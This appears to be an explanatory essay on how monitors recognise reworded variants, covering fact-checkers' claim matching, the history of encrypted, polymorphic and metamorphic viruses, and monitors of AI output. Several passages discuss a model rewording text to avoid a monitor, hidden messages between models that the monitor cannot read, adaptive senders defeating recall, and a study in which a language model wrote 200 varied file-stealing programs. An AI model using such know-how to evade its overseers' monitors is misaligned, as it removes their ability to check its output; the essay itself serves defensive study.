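# Following a message through its rewordings: claim matching, changing malware and monitors of AI output

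## Fixed signatures and how rewording defeats them

A monitor is a program, or sometimes a person, that reads a stream of items and raises an alarm at the ones somebody wants to know about. The items may be files arriving on a computer, sentences in newspapers, or text that an AI system produces. The simplest monitor has a list of signatures (fixed strings, hashes or patterns) and raises an alarm whenever one turns up. It checks an item's surface form, meaning its exact characters or bytes. But people usually care about what a message says or what a program does, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Fact-checkers, antivirus researchers and the people who oversee AI systems have therefore all had to find ways to recognise a variant, a changed version that still counts as the same message or program.

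### The first virus scanners

The earliest file viruses attached identical copies of themselves to one program after another. According to Nachenberg's *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997), researchers at the time analysed each new virus, picked out a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to it and present in every one of its infections, and added that sequence to the scanner as the virus's signature. The scanner searched every executable file on the computer for each signature on its list and reported an infection if it found one. Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, calls these early products "glorified string-searching programs".

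A scanner raises false alarms if the sequence also occurs in innocent programs, and it misses any infections that lack the sequence. A virus that copies itself exactly leaves the same bytes in every file it infects. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, a 1996 white paper also written by Nachenberg, gives this as the reason simple viruses are the easiest to detect.

At first, searching hundreds of kilobytes for hundreds of signatures took a long time on a 4.77 megahertz computer. Researchers noticed that most viruses sat at the beginning or end of the host file and that almost all were shorter than 4 kilobytes. A scanner could therefore find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. A later design started at the program's entry point, the first instruction the computer executes, followed any jump, and searched only the bytes it reached. Both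 shortcuts also assumed that virus authors would keep putting their code where the scanner looked.

Signatures of this kind are still in use. *Body-based Signature Content Format*, part of the manual for the open-source virus scanner ClamAV, defines one as a fragment of the malware's body in hexadecimal notation. The fragment can include wildcards that match any single byte or any number of bytes. Searching for the fragment is quick and gives a yes-or-no result.

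Fixed signatures also make it easy to find out why an alarm went off. When ClamAV began to label two components of the Petya/NotPetya malware as Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, Stevens (2017) ran the scan again with a debugging option, and the scanner printed the signature responsible. It was a single line containing a hash, a file size of 47,616 bytes and a name, and anyone with the file can check it. Alarms are harder to explain when a monitor learns what normal activity looks like and reports departures from it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) notes that analysts often struggle to work out why such a system produced a particular alert, or whether the alert is genuine.

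### What one changed character does

The signature Stevens found was an MD5 hash of the complete file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which for MD5 is 32 hexadecimal digits. The scanner computes the hash of each new file and looks for it in the list. ClamAV's *File hash signatures* recommends this as the easiest kind of signature to make, but warns that it works only against malware that stays the same, because the match fails "as soon as a single byte changes".

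That fragility is deliberate. Cryptographers design hash functions so that people can check whether anyone has tampered with a file, so even the smallest edit should scramble the entire hash. Changing "dog" to "cog" in the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes 81 of the 160 bits in its hash under SHA-1, another widely known function. That is about half, roughly the difference one would expect between the hashes of two unrelated texts. Comparing two hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are.

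A byte sequence is more robust, since a virus writer can alter everything outside the chosen fragment and the signature will still match. ClamAV also offers something in between, a hash of one section of a Windows program, which survives edits to the other sections. But even a simple change to the part being matched defeats these signatures too. In NIST's example, a signature for a malicious e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe" stops matching if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". NIST concludes that signatures are very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against new threats, disguised threats and many variants of known threats.

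The obvious fix is to use a shorter or looser signature. When virus authors began to encrypt the body of the virus, and later to vary even the code that decrypts it, researchers based signatures on the small part that stayed constant. Nachenberg reports that as signatures got smaller, the scanner became more likely to flag clean programs or name the wrong virus. The other fix is to add a signature for every variant, which makes the list grow. In September 2025, ClamAV (2025) reported that its two main signature files were 163 and 62 megabytes and announced that it would retire some of the signatures. After removing them in December, ClamAV listed the files at 85 and 22 megabytes and promised to restore old signatures if the threats returned.

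### Who does the rewording

In the antivirus case, the person changing the program wants to get past the scanner and can test each new version against it. Fact-checkers also have to recognise reworded material, but most of the people who reword a claim in the media aren't trying to evade anyone. They summarise, misremember, translate or mistype it, and a string search still fails. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, keeps watching the media after publishing a fact-check so that it can ask for a correction when a journalist or politician repeats the claim. According to its paper *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021), on any given day it may compare 40 to 80 recent fact-checks with up to 100,000 sentences and expect to find only a few repeats.

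Full Fact built software that learns from examples of matching and non-matching sentences, rather than trying to list every wording in advance. The first version had few examples to learn from and was, by Full Fact's own account, far from perfect. Full Fact's *How thousands of helpers are training up our fact checking AI* (2022) describes how more than four thousand volunteers addressed this by helping to match 250,000 claims.

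A third kind of monitor reads what an AI model writes, either to a user or to another model working on the same task. The wording can change without anyone intending it, because a language model normally picks each word partly by chance and can produce a different text each time it gets the same request. A user may then put the text through a paraphrasing tool, which automatically replaces words and rearranges sentences. A model that had some reason to avoid the monitor could also reword the text itself, with almost no effort. The monitor therefore has to handle accidental variation, as fact-checkers do, and may also have to handle deliberate variation, as virus researchers do.

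### Five versions of one sentence

An invented example makes it easier to compare methods. Suppose a fact-checker has examined the claim "The Northfield reservoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit", found it false, and now wants to know who repeats it. Five sentences come in:

- (a) "The Northfeild resevoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit." (a copy with typing errors)
- (b) "Water in the reservoir at Northfield has ten times as much lead as the law allows." (a paraphrase)
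- (c) "El nivel de plomo del embalse de Northfield es diez veces el límite legal." (a Spanish translation)
- (d) "'The Northfield reservoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit' is false, according to the water company." (a rebuttal)
- (e) "The Eastbrook reservoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit." (the same statement about another reservoir)

The fact-checker wants an alarm for (a), (b) and (c), which all restate the claim. Sentence (d) is a denial of the claim, so there is nothing to correct. Sentence (e) may be true or false, but a fact-check about Northfield cannot settle it. The table shows the results of a string search for three possible signatures: the whole original sentence, its last eight words, and the place name alone.

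| Version | Alarm wanted? | Whole sentence | "contains lead at ten times the legal limit" | "Northfield" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) typing errors | yes | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| (b) paraphrase | yes | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| (c) translation | yes | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| (d) rebuttal | no | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| (e) other reservoir | no | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |

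A signature made of the whole sentence misses all three repeats and raises an alarm only for the rebuttal. Shorter signatures catch more repeats, and the eight-word one also matches the Eastbrook sentence. Combining the two shorter signatures does not help much. A monitor that requires both raises an alarm only for the rebuttal, and one that accepts either raises an alarm for all five sentences.

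A pattern with wildcards for the two letters after "Northf" would catch (a), because it matches both spellings. But whoever writes the pattern has to foresee that particular error, and other people will make different ones.

### Measuring how well a monitor does

Three standard measures put numbers on this, and the "Northfield" column serves to illustrate them. Recall is the share of true matches that the monitor finds, here two out of three. Precision is the share of alarms that are true matches, which happens to be two out of three as well. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm, one out of two. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024), in *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, give the usual formulas:

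- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

A true positive is a correct alarm, a false positive a mistaken one, and a false negative a match that the monitor missed.

The place name looks like a better signature than it is because the five sentences were hand-picked. In a real stream, it would also flag every football result and bus timetable from Northfield. Suppose 100,000 sentences arrive in a day, ten of them repeat the claim, and a monitor finds eight of the ten with a false positive rate of 1%. Its recall is 80%, but it also raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 8 out of 1,008, or less than 1%, and somebody has to read all of those alarms. NIST notes that reducing either false alarms or misses usually increases the other, and that many organisations accept more false alarms to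 miss less, which gives their analysts more work.

### Comparing meanings by number

To do better on (b) and (c), a monitor needs a way to compare sentences that share few or no words. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings typically contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

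Suppose one sentence has the embedding (3, 4) and another has (4, 3). Each embedding describes an arrow from the origin of a graph, and cosine similarity measures how nearly the two arrows point the same way. It is the sum of the item-by-item products (3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24) divided by the product of the arrows' lengths (5 × 5 = 25), which gives 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the similarity between a new sentence and a checked claim exceeds a chosen level.

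The gain is clearest for the Spanish version. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga review experiments on two multilingual collections of social media posts and fact-checks, one covering 27 languages and the other four. In both, BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, performed poorly across languages. Embeddings from models trained on many languages found the matching fact-checks far more effectively.

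The rebuttal and the Eastbrook sentence are still hard cases. Both are about lead in a reservoir and use nearly the same words as the original, so their embeddings may well lie closer to it than the honest paraphrase's does. Full Fact gives a similar pair from politics: in one sentence, Boris Johnson states that inflation fell to 2%, and in the other, Emmanuel Macron does. The two are very similar in meaning, yet either could be true without the other. Perhaps for this reason, Full Fact's matching software combines embeddings with BM25 and a component that recognises names; a small neural network then estimates the probability of a match (Corney, 2022, *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims*). Recognising names should help to tell Northfield from Eastbrook, but it doesn't help with the rebuttal, which uses the same name as the original.

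## Deciding when two messages count as the same

Before anyone can build or test a matching system, someone has to decide what counts as a match. The rebuttal of the Northfield claim repeats the claim word for word to deny it, and whether it belongs with the other versions depends on what the monitor is for. Fact-checkers have written several definitions of a match, and pairs like this claim and its rebuttal match under some of them but not others.

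### Truth conditions

Full Fact defines a match by truth conditions, meaning what the world would have to be like for a statement to be true. "It is raining in London" is true if it is in fact raining in London. Write t(c) for the truth conditions of a claim c. A newly seen claim u then matches an already checked claim v if

t(u) = t(v)

Messages u and v are true in exactly the same possible states of the world, so a fact-checker who has shown that v is false knows that u is false too, without researching it again. Wording and language don't affect whether two messages match, so the paraphrase (b) and the Spanish translation (c) both match the original.

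Matching is stricter than similarity of meaning. Full Fact's sentences about Boris Johnson and Emmanuel Macron are close in meaning but do not match. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar pair from India. One message warns about a fake picture of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the other about a fake picture of the cricketer Virat Kohli. The wording is otherwise almost the same, but the pair's label is "Very Dissimilar".

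### Vague, dated and one-way claims

Few real claims have truth conditions as exact as the formula implies. "The legal limit" for lead differs between countries, and "contains" could refer to one sample or a yearly average. Full Fact accepts that all claims are ambiguous, and in practice it requires only that two claims have approximately equal truth conditions.

Dates cause a different problem. Full Fact pointed out in 2021 that "inflation is 2.5%" had been true in the UK for only five months of the previous ten years. Two identical sentences written at different times can therefore differ in whether they are true, and a string search would wrongly match them. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) studied whether Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write for each other's posts, could be reused on another network, Bluesky. One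 note corrected a post saying that temperatures in a country were reaching 55°C that day, when measurements were closer to 47°C. A later post said that 55°C was forecast for the next day. Both posts give the same place and number, but a measurement from one day cannot show that a forecast for a later day is wrong.

Sometimes a reader can't tell what a sentence claims without its context. One post in the same study read, "That guy is only sorry because he got caught." The post didn't identify anyone, but the language model judging the match had been given a note about a celebrity's apology. It treated "that guy" as the celebrity and accepted the note.

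One-way matches need the most care. If inflation is "exactly 2.9%", it is also "about 3%", but it could be about 3% without being exactly 2.9%. Full Fact suggests relaxing the definition for some tasks so that an existing fact-check can cover such pairs. It then writes that the new claim is true if and only if the checked one is, which goes too far, because the verdict carries over in one direction only:

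- If "about 3%" is false, "exactly 2.9%" is false too. If "about 3%" is true, "exactly 2.9%" remains open.
- If "exactly 2.9%" is true, "about 3%" is true too. If "exactly 2.9%" is false, "about 3%" remains open.

Suppose the real lead level at Northfield is twice the legal limit. The fact-checker was right to call "ten times" false, but a newspaper that prints "The Northfield reservoir contains more lead than the law allows" has nothing to correct, even though the original claim implies that sentence. *FactReview* (2026), which checks claims in scientific papers, has a rule for this kind of case. A result under narrower conditions doesn't match a broader claim if the omitted conditions could change whether the claim is true.

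### Entailment

In language processing, one claim textually entails another if a reasonable person who reads the first would also believe the second. Two claims that entail each other will usually have the same truth conditions, so Full Fact mentions two-way entailment as an alternative definition of a match. This definition relies on everyday judgement rather than strict logic, which makes it easier to explain to the people who label examples.

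Choi and Ferrara (2023), in *Automated Claim Matching with Large Language Models*, used entailment to test FACT-GPT, their system for finding posts that repeat debunked claims. They paired 1,225 false claims about Covid-19 with tweets and asked paid online workers to choose between three labels:

- entailment: if the tweet is true, the claim is true
- contradiction: if the tweet is true, the claim is false
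- neutral: the tweet doesn't settle the claim either way

In one example, someone tweets that their father got vaccinated and that they have just connected him to Bluetooth. The debunked claim is that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. One father's case wouldn't prove that vaccinated people in general do this, but most readers would see the tweet and the claim as the same story or joke.

Because order matters, five workers judged each pair from tweet to claim and five from claim to tweet. Choi and Ferrara counted a pair as entailment if a majority chose that label in either order, but as contradiction only if a majority chose it in both. This gave 791 entailments (64.6%), 365 neutral pairs and 69 contradictions, averaged over different ways of breaking ties. A shorter paper, *FACT-GPT* (Choi and Ferrara, 2024), describes a plain majority vote on 1,225 pairs and reports 647 entailments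 (52.8%), 433 neutral pairs, 90 contradictions and 55 ties. The looser either-order rule probably explains much of the difference.

That rule also ignores which message entails the other. A tweet that entails a false claim is itself false and helps spread it, but the rule gives the same label to a tweet that the false claim entails, which may be true, like the newspaper's sentence about Northfield.

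### Would the same fact-check settle it?

Many researchers use a looser working test. Kazemi and colleagues define claim matching as finding pairs of messages that one fact-check can serve. Under this test, two messages can match even if they contradict each other. In *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching*, Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025) call "the sky is blue" and "the sky is red" definite matches, because checking one also checks the other.

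Language models may not apply this definition of a match. In a second paper, *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025) showed models some matching and non-matching pairs and had them write their own instructions for the task. The resulting instructions were based on the assumption that contradictory claims cannot match. Models following them rejected a pair of claims, one that the series "Friends" would stay on Netflix through 2019 and the other that it would leave after 2018. The pair matches under the human definition because the same evidence settles both claims.

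The Northfield rebuttal passes the looser test as well, because the fact-check that found the lead claim false also shows that the denial is right. But a monitor that counts every passing message would report the water company's statement as another repeat of the lead claim, even though it contradicts the claim.

Shaar, Georgiev and colleagues (2021), in *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers*, gave two labels to each pair of a new sentence and a previously checked claim. The stance label records whether the checked claim agrees or disagrees with the new sentence. The verdict label records whether the old fact-check is enough to call the new sentence true or false. They labelled 1,694 pairs, in which sentences from seven political speeches and interviews were matched to claims that the US website PolitiFact had checked. Of these, 412 had a clear stance and only 198 had a clear verdict.

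An interview with Donald Trump shows how the two labels can differ. Trump said that the immigration agency ICE was getting members of the gang MS-13 out "by the thousands". PolitiFact had rated an almost identical statement from the month before mostly false, and that rating is enough to judge the interview claim. It also rated as false a later statement by Trump about having watched ICE "liberate towns" from the gang. That statement agrees with the interview claim in stance but provides no verdict on it, because the false rating doesn't show how many people ICE removed. A verdict can also be missing because the old rating was unclear, such as "half-true".

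### How far annotators agree

Kazemi and colleagues found that asking annotators directly whether one fact-check would cover two messages didn't work well, because it made them speculate about a hypothetical fact-check and not all of them were fact-checkers. They instead asked how similar the claims were, on a four-point scale, and wrote the instructions so that "Very Similar" meant one fact-check could serve both messages and "Somewhat Similar" meant it could serve them in part. For instance, two rumours about the army enforcing a curfew in Mumbai were only somewhat similar, because one gave the length as seven days to two weeks, and the other gave it as ten days and included the city of Pune.

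Other projects have used different criteria. *Breaking Language Barriers with MMTweets* (2023) uses three labels: exact match, partial match and irrelevant. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) counted a fact-checked claim as relevant to a post if the post implied the claim and the claim might help verify the post. Arora and colleagues asked whether a note would help keep a reasonable reader from being misled.

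Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters because most candidate pairs don't match, so two annotators who reject most pairs will often agree by chance. Arora and colleagues' two annotators gave the same answer for 92.8% of 11,900 pairs. One accepted 7.8% of the pairs and the other 10.7%, so they would have agreed on about 83.2% even if each had chosen which pairs to accept at random. Kappa is therefore (0.928 − 0.832) / (1 − 0.832), or about 0.57.

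| Source | What annotators judged | Pairs in the dataset | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | very similar, or not | 2,343 | 0.64 to 0.91, depending on language |
| Shaar and colleagues | stance; verdict | 1,694 | 0.416; 0.420 |
| *Breaking Language Barriers with MMTweets* | exact match, partial match or irrelevant | 4,594 | 0.5 (on a subset) |
| Vykopal and colleagues | relevant, or not | 16,000 | 0.60 and 0.62 (in separate tests) |
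| Arora and colleagues | note applies, or not | 11,900 | 0.573 |

These figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that similarity is much easier to judge than the rest. Kazemi and colleagues used a version of kappa in which chance agreement depends only on the number of possible labels. With two labels, chance agreement is always 50%, and by that measure Arora and colleagues' annotators would score about 0.86 instead of 0.57.

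The choice of pairs matters at least as much. When Arora and colleagues had annotators check 186 pairs that their software had already accepted as matches, the annotators agreed on only 74.2% of them, and kappa fell to 0.297. In 14 of the 48 disagreements, they differed over whether the post made a factual claim or only expressed an opinion or reaction. Another 13 came from reading or attention errors. Half of the 48 involved just two notes, whose corrections were ambiguous.

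Judges can disagree even when the question is strict. For *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews, a language model judged whether pairs of claims expressed the same proposition. A person judged 150 of those pairs again and agreed with the model on 89.3% of them. Agreement was lowest, at 84%, for a set of claims that were often long or missing their context. Recall and precision figures for matching systems depend on labels like these, which are least certain for the close pairs that a system most needs to get right.

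### Programs, AI output and hidden messages

Full Fact's formula is a case of a more general definition, in which x and y count as the same if f(x) = f(y), where f is a function that keeps what matters about an item and ignores the rest. For claims, f gives the truth conditions. This definition sorts items into separate groups, whereas approximate equality may not, because each item in a chain can nearly match the next while the last is very different from the first.

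For programs, f could give the behaviour, meaning everything the program does for every input. This fits code that rewrites its own body while keeping its function. No general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so analysts have to compare the behaviour they can observe. The other common choice is the family, meaning programs that descend from the same code. A new version that sends stolen files to a different server behaves differently but belongs to the same family. Repairing an infected computer requires knowing the behaviour, while the family is more useful for tracing who wrote the malware.

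It is often better to compare two AI outputs by the assistance they give, meaning what the reader can do after reading each one. Truth conditions don't work for much of what an AI system writes, because an instruction such as "close the left valve first" is neither true nor false. Comparing assistance can separate texts that look almost identical, since a single wrong quantity may make a recipe useless. It can also group a denial with the thing it denies. "It is a myth that you can make this poison as follows", followed by the full working method, helps a poisoner as much as the method alone.

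For a hidden message, f gives the content that the intended receiver recovers. How similar two cover texts look doesn't reliably show whether they carry the same message. The monitor may be unable to compute f, because f depends on a key or an agreement that only the sender and receiver know.

### The five versions under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the Northfield sentences. To judge assistance, suppose an AI system wrote each sentence for a reader who wants to know whether the Northfield water is safe to drink. To judge the hidden message, suppose two people have agreed that any mention of Northfield means "go ahead" and any mention of Eastbrook means "wait".

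| Version | Same truth conditions | Entailment label | Same fact-check settles it | Same assistance | Same hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) typing errors | yes | entailment | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) paraphrase | yes | entailment | yes | yes | yes |
| (c) translation | yes | entailment | yes | yes, if the reader knows Spanish | yes |
| (d) rebuttal | no | contradiction | yes | no | yes |
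| (e) other reservoir | no | neutral | no | no | no |

The entries assume that all five sentences refer to the same period and the same legal limit. The table has no column for similarity of meaning because it would probably be high for all five. It has no column for code either, but the two awkward sentences, (d) and (e), have counterparts in code. Sentence (d) resembles a removal tool that contains a virus's byte sequence so that it can recognise the virus, and (e) resembles a program redirected at a new target.

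The definitions agree about (a), (b), (c) and (e), and the rebuttal is the only version on which they divide.

### Choosing the definition by the action

Whether the rebuttal (d) should count as a match depends on how the match will be used. If the monitor only shows old fact-checks to a journalist, the same-fact-check test is good enough, because the journalist will see that (d) is a denial and may even find it useful. If Full Fact wants to request a correction, it needs a sentence that asserts the false claim, so comparing truth conditions is the better test.

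Attaching a label falls between these. Arora and colleagues allow a note on a literally true post if the note supplies context without which readers would be misled. This standard is looser than requiring equal truth conditions. But they exclude posts that already contain the correction, as (d) does. If the software labels (d) by mistake, readers see a denial above a fact-check that supports it, which does little harm.

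Removing (d) by mistake would be much worse, because it would take down the water company's correction and readers would have no way of noticing. The EU's Court of Justice set a fairly narrow rule for removal in a case about Facebook (CJEU, 2019). A court can order a platform to remove content "equivalent" to a post already found illegal, but only if the message is essentially unchanged and the new wording doesn't force the platform to make its own assessment. The platform may use automated tools to find such content, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A plain paraphrase like (b) would probably qualify for removal. The newspaper's weaker sentence about lead above the legal limit would not, because the platform would have to work out whether it was still false.

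Matches can therefore be looser for labelling a message than for removing it, but wrong labels can also do harm. Arora and colleagues warn that a wrongly attached note can misrepresent what somebody said or draw unwanted attention to them. For the final decision, they chose the model that made the fewest false matches, even though it rejected about a third of the correct ones. Kazemi and colleagues had their system group only the most similar messages automatically and left fact-checkers to confirm or reject the weaker matches.

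The case for a strict definition of removal depends on how much harm a wrong removal does, and for some AI output, failing to remove a message does more. If a monitor withholds a harmless answer about a poison, the user loses one answer and can ask again, but if it lets through a "myth" that contains the full working method, someone may die. For that kind of output, it makes sense to block a denial that includes the recipe as well as the recipe itself.

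## How messages and malicious programs change, and what stays constant

The definition of sameness determines which changes a monitor has to tolerate. The next step is to list those changes and identify what each one leaves unchanged. Anything that stays the same across all variants is an invariant, and a monitor that checks for an invariant can detect variants nobody has seen before.

If x and y count as the same when f(x) = f(y), then an invariant is any feature g for which

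f(x) = f(y) implies g(x) = g(y)

By this definition f is itself an invariant, but often nobody can compute it, as with the full behaviour of a program. Defenders therefore look for a g that is easy to check, such as a run of bytes. The implication holds in only one direction, so a harmless item can share the feature, and a good invariant must also be rare elsewhere.

A feature that appears in every variant collected so far may not be an invariant. The three repeats of the Northfield claim, (a), (b) and (c), all contain the letters "Northf", but a signature based on those letters would miss a repeat that misspelled the name as "Nothfield". To trust a feature, a defender needs a reason why every variant must have it. Antivirus researchers found several such reasons, and virus writers then removed them one at a time.

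### Encrypted viruses

The first file viruses made identical copies of themselves, so every byte stayed constant. Cascade, from 1987, was one of the first viruses to use encryption. In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie describe its layout as a constant decryption routine followed by an encrypted body. Most encrypted viruses choose a new key for each infection, so the body looks different every time.

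Nachenberg illustrates this with letters. If the virus moves each letter forward by one, "VIRUS" becomes "WJSVT", and if it moves them by two, the result is "XKTWU". The instruction to move the letters back has to stay readable, because the computer must carry it out before it can read anything else. Researchers therefore looked at the decryption routine, which in most of these viruses had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes. That was usually enough to find the virus, though a match on the routine alone doesn't show exactly what the encrypted body contains.

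### Polymorphic viruses

To get rid of that invariant, a virus has to change its decryption routine without breaking it. Nachenberg points out that random changes would most likely crash the host program and so reveal the virus to the user. Virus writers instead built mutation engines, which write a different routine with the same function for each infection. The virus 1260, from 1990, usually counts as the first polymorphic virus. Some later engines could produce billions of billions of billions of routines.

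Some viruses fell in between, such as Win95/Memorial, which could build only 96 different routines. Ször and Ferrie call this design oligomorphic. Writing a signature for each routine would have been possible but impractical, and some of the products they tested did not detect them all.

A polymorphic virus changes its decryption routine, but the body it decrypts stays the same. The virus can't run until it has decrypted that body, so an unchanged copy has to be in the computer's memory at some point. Scanners therefore began to run suspect programs in a simulated computer and search its memory. Sometimes this was unnecessary, because a mutation engine was less random than its author intended and a single pattern with wildcards matched everything it produced.

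Missing a few variants does more damage in malware scanning than in fact-checking. When one well-known mutation engine first appeared, most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. If the owner replaces only the files the scanner finds, the missed ones keep infecting others. Eventually, every file on the machine may carry an infection that the scanner can't detect.

### Metamorphic viruses

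A metamorphic virus has no constant body, even in memory, because it rewrites its own code. Early ones still had enough constant code to detect. Win95/Regswap, from December 1998, changed only which of the processor's registers (small storage slots) its instructions used, so a pattern with wildcards for the registers could match it. Win32/Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines into any of 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but a signature taken from inside one subroutine matches the virus in every order.

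Win32/Evol, which appeared two months later, replaced instructions with equivalent ones and even changed its numerical constants. According to Ször and Ferrie, a pattern based on those constants stops working after the third generation. A researcher who had collected only early copies could easily have assumed that the constants never changed.

Win95/Zmist, from around the start of 2001, went further by taking a host program apart, moving the host's code aside to make room for its own, and rebuilding the whole file. It could also add jumps and filler instructions. Simile, from 2002, also rewrote its entire body.

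Jumps and filler change where an instruction is in the file, but they don't change the order in which the computer executes the instructions that matter. Ször and Ferrie report that Zmist became comparatively easy to detect with a tool that separates code into instructions and tracks that order. Another invariant appears when a virus requests a service from the operating system, which accepts requests only in a fixed form. ACG, an older metamorphic virus, varied the code leading up to such a request, but in one class of ACG viruses the registers always held the same two values when the virus made the request.

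Zmist also left a trace in the structure of infected files. In its encrypted form, it made one section of the program at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk. Ordinary compressed programs can have the same difference, so a scanner relying on it would raise false alarms. A scanner can also rule out a virus if it finds an instruction that no version of that virus contains.

| Type | Example | What changes between copies | Invariant |
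|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | first file viruses | nothing | every byte |
| Encrypted | Cascade (1987) | the encrypted body | the decryption routine |
| Polymorphic | 1260 (1990) | the encrypted body and the routine | the decrypted body, in memory |
| Metamorphic | Zmist (2001), Simile (2002) | the whole body | depends on the virus: often execution order or requests to the operating system |

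Moving down the table, the invariant gets further from the bytes in the file and takes more work to check.

### Changes to text

People can reword a sentence much more freely than a virus writer can rewrite code, because the code still has to run. It helps to sort the changes by what they leave the same.

| What the change keeps | Example | What a monitor can still compare |
|---|---|---|
| nearly all the characters | "The Northfield reservoir contains lead at ten times the leagl limit." | short runs of characters |
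| the words | "Lead at ten times the legal limit: the Northfield reservoir contains it." | words, whatever their order |
| the meaning of the sentence | the paraphrase (b) and the translation (c) | who or what the sentence is about, what it asserts, and how much |
| the topic only | "People in Northfield are worried about lead in the reservoir." | the subject |

Keeping more of a message's wording doesn't always keep more of its meaning. Adding "not" reverses a claim but barely changes its text.

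Names and numbers often survive both paraphrase and translation because there are few other ways to write them. But a number can change while the claim stays the same. If the legal limit is 10 micrograms of lead per litre, "Each litre in the Northfield reservoir contains 100 micrograms of lead" makes the same claim as the original, and a monitor can't match the two unless it has the limit. A name can also disappear, as in the social media post about "that guy".

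A new sentence that keeps only the topic of the original is not a variant of it under a definition based on truth conditions. The fact-checker has nothing to correct, whether or not the worried residents are right about the lead.

Instructions are closer to code. Someone who rewords a recipe can change nearly every sentence, but the quantities and the order of the steps must survive in some form for the recipe to work. This is a reason to have monitors of AI output check for both, just as there is reason to have virus scanners check execution order.

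### Accidental edits and adaptive senders

The same edit can need a different defence depending on who makes it. The habits of people who mistype or misremember a claim change slowly, so past examples are a fair guide to future ones. Their mistakes also vary from person to person, so a claim that many people repeat is unlikely to escape a monitor altogether. If the monitor catches each repeat with a probability of 80%, and the repeats are independent, it will miss all three repeats of a claim only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

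An adaptive sender sees which messages get through and changes the rest accordingly. If a monitor has 80% recall on accidental edits, a sender who tries ten independent wordings has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance that at least one gets through. The sender can then reuse that wording, and the monitor will miss it every time. Recall measured on accidental edits is therefore a poor predictor of how well the monitor will catch someone who is trying to avoid it.

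Some deliberate changes fall in between. A metamorphic virus rewrites itself at random, without feedback on which copies a scanner caught, although its author may well test new versions against scanners.

When a sender adapts, the value of monitoring an invariant depends on how hard it is to change. A fraudster can keep rewording a message with little effort, but the message must still include a working link or bank account, which is harder to replace. Monitoring the link is therefore usually better than monitoring the wording.

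### How much one model varies its code

A language model that writes a program from scratch each time makes deliberate variation much easier. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) measures how much variety this produces. The researchers collected 200 working versions of a small file-stealing program written by Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. For half, they didn't mention variety, and for the other half they asked the model to make each version different from earlier ones. Each program had three separate parts to find, encrypt and send files, and a main script that ran them.

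To compare two versions of a part, the researchers turned each into a tree that represents the structure of its code. They counted the fewest nodes they had to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other, then divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree. This structural distance ranges from 0, for identical structures, to 1. If the larger tree has 200 nodes and the change takes 48 edits, the distance is 48 / 200 = 0.24.

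The researchers also ran a clustering program, which groups versions with enough close neighbours and leaves the rest unclustered. Finally, they looked for signatures, which in this study were runs of one to ten consecutive words or symbols of code.

| Part | Mean distance, variety not requested | Mean distance, variety requested | Unclustered, variety requested | Signatures needed to match all 100, variety requested |
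|---|---|---|---|---|
| finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 93% | up to 2 |
| encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 | 88% | up to 2 |
| sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 2% | 1 |
| main script | 0.085 | 0.38 | 90% | 1 |

Even when the researchers did not ask for variety, the three working parts had mean distances of 0.24 to 0.38. Some of that distance came from real differences in method. Of the 100 encryption parts produced without the request, 89 used one standard family of cipher designs, but when the researchers asked for variety, every version used a design of its own.

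The clustering figures make the effect of asking for variety look larger than it was. With the request, at least 88% of versions were unclustered for three of the four parts, but for the file-finding part the share was already 91% without it. For the sending part, the share fell from 81% to 2% with the request, although the mean distance between versions hardly changed. The researchers set the maximum distance between neighbours separately for each set of versions, and for the sending part it was 0.05 in one set and 0.35 in the other. This difference probably explains most of the fall. By mean distance, asking for variety made a large difference only to the main script.

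Despite all this variety, a single signature caught every complete program. It matched the fixed names and arguments that one part of the program uses to call another. Without a request for variety, the encryption part alone needed up to three signatures, but every complete program also contains the main script, which needs only one. To limit false alarms, the researchers excluded signatures containing only standard programming terms. This is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than a test on harmless programs would be, especially for one-word signatures.

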